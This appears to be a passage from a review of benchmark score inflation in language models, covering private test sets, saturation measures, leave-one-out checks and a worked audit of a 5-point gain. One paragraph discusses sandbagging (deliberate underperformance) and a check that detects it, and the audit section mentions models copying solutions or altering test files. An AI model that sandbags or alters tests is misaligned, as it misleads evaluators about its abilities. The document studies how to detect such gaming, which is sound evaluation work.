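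Test questions are harder to keep secret with language models than with pupils. An evaluator who tests a commercial model through its developer's servers has to send the developer every question, and the developer could store them. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend regularly replacing questions or limiting how often anyone can use them. Published scores also leak information, even if the questions stay secret. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the ARC Prize organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

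The main objection to private tests is that outsiders have to trust whoever runs them. Scale AI, for example, sells training data to AI developers and also ranks models on private tests. Truong and colleagues warn that its training data and its tests may contain similar tasks, which would favour its customers. A government body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face recognition systems on secret images, doesn't have this commercial conflict. Truong and colleagues use economic theory and examples to argue for keeping test content private and test design public, but they don't measure how much score inflation this would prevent.

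One economic model, applied to aggregate scores, implies that a cautious developer will spread its effort over more of the tests if the evaluator announces two possible sets of weights and picks one at random. Randomising the weights makes it riskier to prepare for just a few benchmarks, but it does not make general test technique less valuable.

### Comparing public and private halves

Some benchmarks publish half of their questions and keep the rest private, so models' scores on the two halves can always be compared. *GIM* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.97 between the public and private scores of 47 model configurations, and no model did conspicuously better on the public half. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a tool-use benchmark with 500 public and 500 private tasks, found larger gaps. On average, OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on the public tasks, Google's 5.2, Anthropic's 4.8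 and open models 3.8.

Nearly all the models did better on the public tasks, so those tasks may be easier. The differences between developers are more informative, but the groups are small. *MCP-Atlas* treats the pattern as a reason to investigate rather than as evidence of contamination.

Scoring entries on private tasks can also change their ranking. In a competition described in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), one entry scored 45% on the public tasks and 64% on the private ones. On the private tasks, it would have ranked above several entries that had beaten it by 18 points on the public ones. Most of the published scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were very few tasks, so chance may explain much of the reversal.

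*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, concludes that a model has seen the public questions if its public score is much higher than its private one. A small gap doesn't rule out over-optimisation, though. Evaluators usually create the public and private sets by splitting one collection of questions at random, so practice on Thai legal questions in general would raise both scores.

### Why private tests can still saturate

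Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They judged 29 of them highly saturated and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are near its ceiling and too close together to tell the models apart. This is a different problem from inflation, where a score overstates what a model can do, so the finding does not necessarily contradict the case for private tests.

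Saturation and memorisation of test answers can each occur without the other. If every leading model gets 98% on newly written addition problems, the test is saturated because the models can add. If a model would score 30% on a hard test without memorisation but has memorised half of the answers, it will score about 65%, which is inflated but far from saturation. Keeping the test secret can prevent memorisation, but it can't prevent saturation caused by real improvement.

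The comparison is also very weak, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with its standard error:

$$S = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right].$$

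A value of $S$ near 1 means that the top models are almost indistinguishable. The standard error is calculated with the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 87% on 1,000 questions. This method gives $S = 0.87$, which counts as high saturation, while the ordinary standard error gives $S = 0.01$, which counts as low. When $S$ was recalculated with the actual number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five classes, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The figure of 29 saturated benchmarks therefore depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated.

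They recommend larger tests and regular updates. Larger tests distinguish models better, but this is partly built into the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Older benchmarks were also more likely to be saturated (55% of those over five years old, compared with 43% of those under two), but this trend was not statistically significant by itself.

### Leaving one benchmark out

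An evaluator with access only to published scores can check whether each score is consistent with the others. The evaluator removes one benchmark, recalculates the index from the rest, and uses it to predict the model's score on the missing benchmark. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. Repeating this for every benchmark shows which scores differ most from their predictions.

Removing a benchmark from the average before comparing its score with that average matters most when there are few benchmarks. If one of four scores is inflated by 20 points, it raises the average of all four by 5 and so appears only 15 points too high, whereas it appears the full 20 points too high against the average of the other three. Zhu also keeps the models under test out of the fit, so that their scores can't influence the formula that predicts them.

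For a simple average of $J$ benchmarks, suppose inflation adds $h_b$ points to the score on benchmark $b$. The residual on that benchmark changes by

$$h_b - \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{c \neq b} h_c.$$

If every $h_b$ is the same, the change is zero and the check detects nothing. If training inflates half of 20 benchmarks by 8 points, the inflated ten look about 4 points too high and the other ten about 4 points too low. An evaluator could easily conclude that the model is strong in some areas and weak in others.

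Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, also makes scores unreliable, but they understate a model's ability rather than overstate it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested a check for unusual patterns of answers. The check caught models that underperformed on selected questions but mostly missed those that underperformed on every question.

Predictions are also too imprecise to reveal moderate inflation, as BenchPress's errors suggested. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) predicted scores on each of four benchmarks from 13 or 14 others. Even with the most training data available, the average error was between 4 and 10 points, and doubling the number of models from 64 to 128 barely reduced it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos examined 49 benchmarks in this way, and for 14 of them, half of the predictions missed by about 15% of the score or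 more.

Grouping the benchmarks can reduce this noise. Ho and colleagues calculated their index separately for benchmarks that developers had "optimized for" and for the rest. Capability was on average 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a ninth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant. They counted a benchmark as optimised for if any leading developer had ever published a score on it. This definition is loose because developers can prepare for a benchmark without publishing a score, or publish a score without having prepared.

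Leaving out a benchmark can also show how much a conclusion depends on it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) did this for agent benchmarks and found that the effect depended on which one was left out. The calculation takes almost no work once the scores are available. The main objection to treating a large residual as evidence of inflation is that it may reflect a real strength.

### Reporting a profile instead of one number

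A profile shows where a model's score comes from. HARMONY, a measure proposed by Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, describes how evenly a model performs across the topics within a benchmark. It first groups questions to which the model responds in similar ways. If group $i$ contains a share $w_i$ of the questions and the model's accuracy on it is $a_i$, each group gets a weight

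$$p_i \propto w_i \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{a_i - \mu}{b}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the model's overall accuracy and $b$ sets how quickly the weight falls for groups far from it. HARMONY is then

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

for $k$ groups. It equals 1 when all the groups have equal weight, and it is lower when a few groups dominate.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated it for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They then removed very similar questions, pruning the benchmarks with low values most heavily. Accuracy on the reading test BoolQ changed little, but accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical test, often shifted significantly. A PubMedQA score therefore depends more on how many questions its makers included on each topic than a BoolQ score does. However, removing more questions could itself cause larger changes.

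The measure has a serious weakness. Because $b$ grows with the spread of the accuracies, a model with large differences between groups can score the same as one with small differences. Suppose a benchmark has four groups of equal size. One model scores 66%, 68%, 72% and 74% on them, and another scores 50%, 60%, 80% and 90%. Both have an average of 70% and a HARMONY of 0.97, although the second model's accuracies are far less even. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intended to measure the shape of the distribution and not the size of the differences, but a reader who wants to know whether an average hides a weak area needs the size, so the four accuracies would be more useful.

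HARMONY is easy to compute if the groups already exist, but the original method for finding them needs the model's probabilities, which developers may not disclose. Like many checks for inflation, it misses increases that are equal across groups, so adding 5 points to every group's score leaves it unchanged.

A profile can also cover a whole index. One Bayesian version of the Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model four abilities, which roughly represent abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agent tasks and older question-answering tests. If $\theta_{ik}$ is model $i$'s ability of type $k$, its expected score on benchmark $b$ is

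$$g_b + (1-g_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\theta_{ik} - d_b\right),$$

where $g_b$ is the score from guessing, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_{bk}$ is how much the benchmark depends on each ability. The fit produces a range of plausible values for each ability. Two models with the same overall index can then have visibly different strengths, and a wide range warns readers that there is little evidence behind an estimate.

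This version predicts missing scores better than one with a single ability, but the data barely support it. Only about 6% of the possible scores exist, and without extra assumptions, repeated fits produced different sets of four abilities. One of these assumptions is that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. That is reasonable for forecasting but awkward for an audit, because it biases the fit towards finding an improvement in each new release. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs reached a different solution, which changed the positions of some older models on the agent scale.

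When test practice raises every score, this version counts the gain as ability, just as the single index does. Its ranges reflect only noise and missing data, so they would narrow as more of these inflated scores were added.

### A worked audit of a 5-point gain

Suppose an index averages 20 benchmarks with 500 questions each. A developer's old model scores 60, and its new one scores 65. An evaluator who wants to know how much of the gain is real should start with the checks that take the least effort.

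The evaluator first runs both models on the same version of the index, with the same tools and time limits. If the gain disappears, it came from differences in the setup. Here it stays at 5 points. Each benchmark score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.7, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gain.

Next, the evaluator compares the gains on individual benchmarks and recalculates the index with each one left out in turn. The four coding scores have risen by 17 points each and the other 16 by 2, so the index would have risen by only 2 points without the coding tests. The new model may have become much better at coding, or its developer may have prepared for those tests. If all 20 scores had risen by 5, the evaluator would have learned nothing from this step and would have had to skip to the outside evidence.

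The evaluator then reads the coding tasks and the records of the new model's attempts. If the model copied solutions or altered test files in some runs, that would explain some of the gain, and the evaluator should rescore those runs before going further. In this example, there are no such runs.

New coding questions are worth paying for only at this stage, because they are expensive to write and sending them to the developer's servers may reveal them. Both models are run on four new tests of 500 questions each. A gain of 17 points on the new questions would rule out memorised answers as the explanation, but not practice on that type of question. No gain would suggest that the improvement was confined to the public tests. Suppose the new model gains 17 points on one test but only 5 on each of the other three. Each 12-point shortfall is about three times its standard error of roughly 4 points.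 Subtracting the three shortfalls takes 36 points from the total, which reduces the gain in the index by 1.8 points, to 3.2.

That remainder could still come from better test technique. To find out, the evaluator needs tasks that look nothing like the benchmarks, such as work from the organisation that plans to use the model, marked by specialists who don't know which model produced it. If the new model does better on these tasks, the gain is probably real and useful. If a large enough trial finds no difference, the remaining gain is either shared error or an improvement that doesn't help with this work. For open models, giving both models the same practice and then retesting them could help to distinguish these explanations.

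A trial large enough to confirm the gain is expensive. Index points don't convert directly into success on real tasks, but suppose the evaluator wants to detect a 3-point difference in success rate. If the two models' outcomes differ on 20% of the tasks, the trial needs about 900 tasks for that difference to reach two standard errors. With 200 tasks, the standard error is 3.2 points, as large as the gain being tested. An evaluator who can afford only 200 tasks should report that 1.8 of the 5 points didn't carry over to new questions and that the other 3.2 are unconfirmed.
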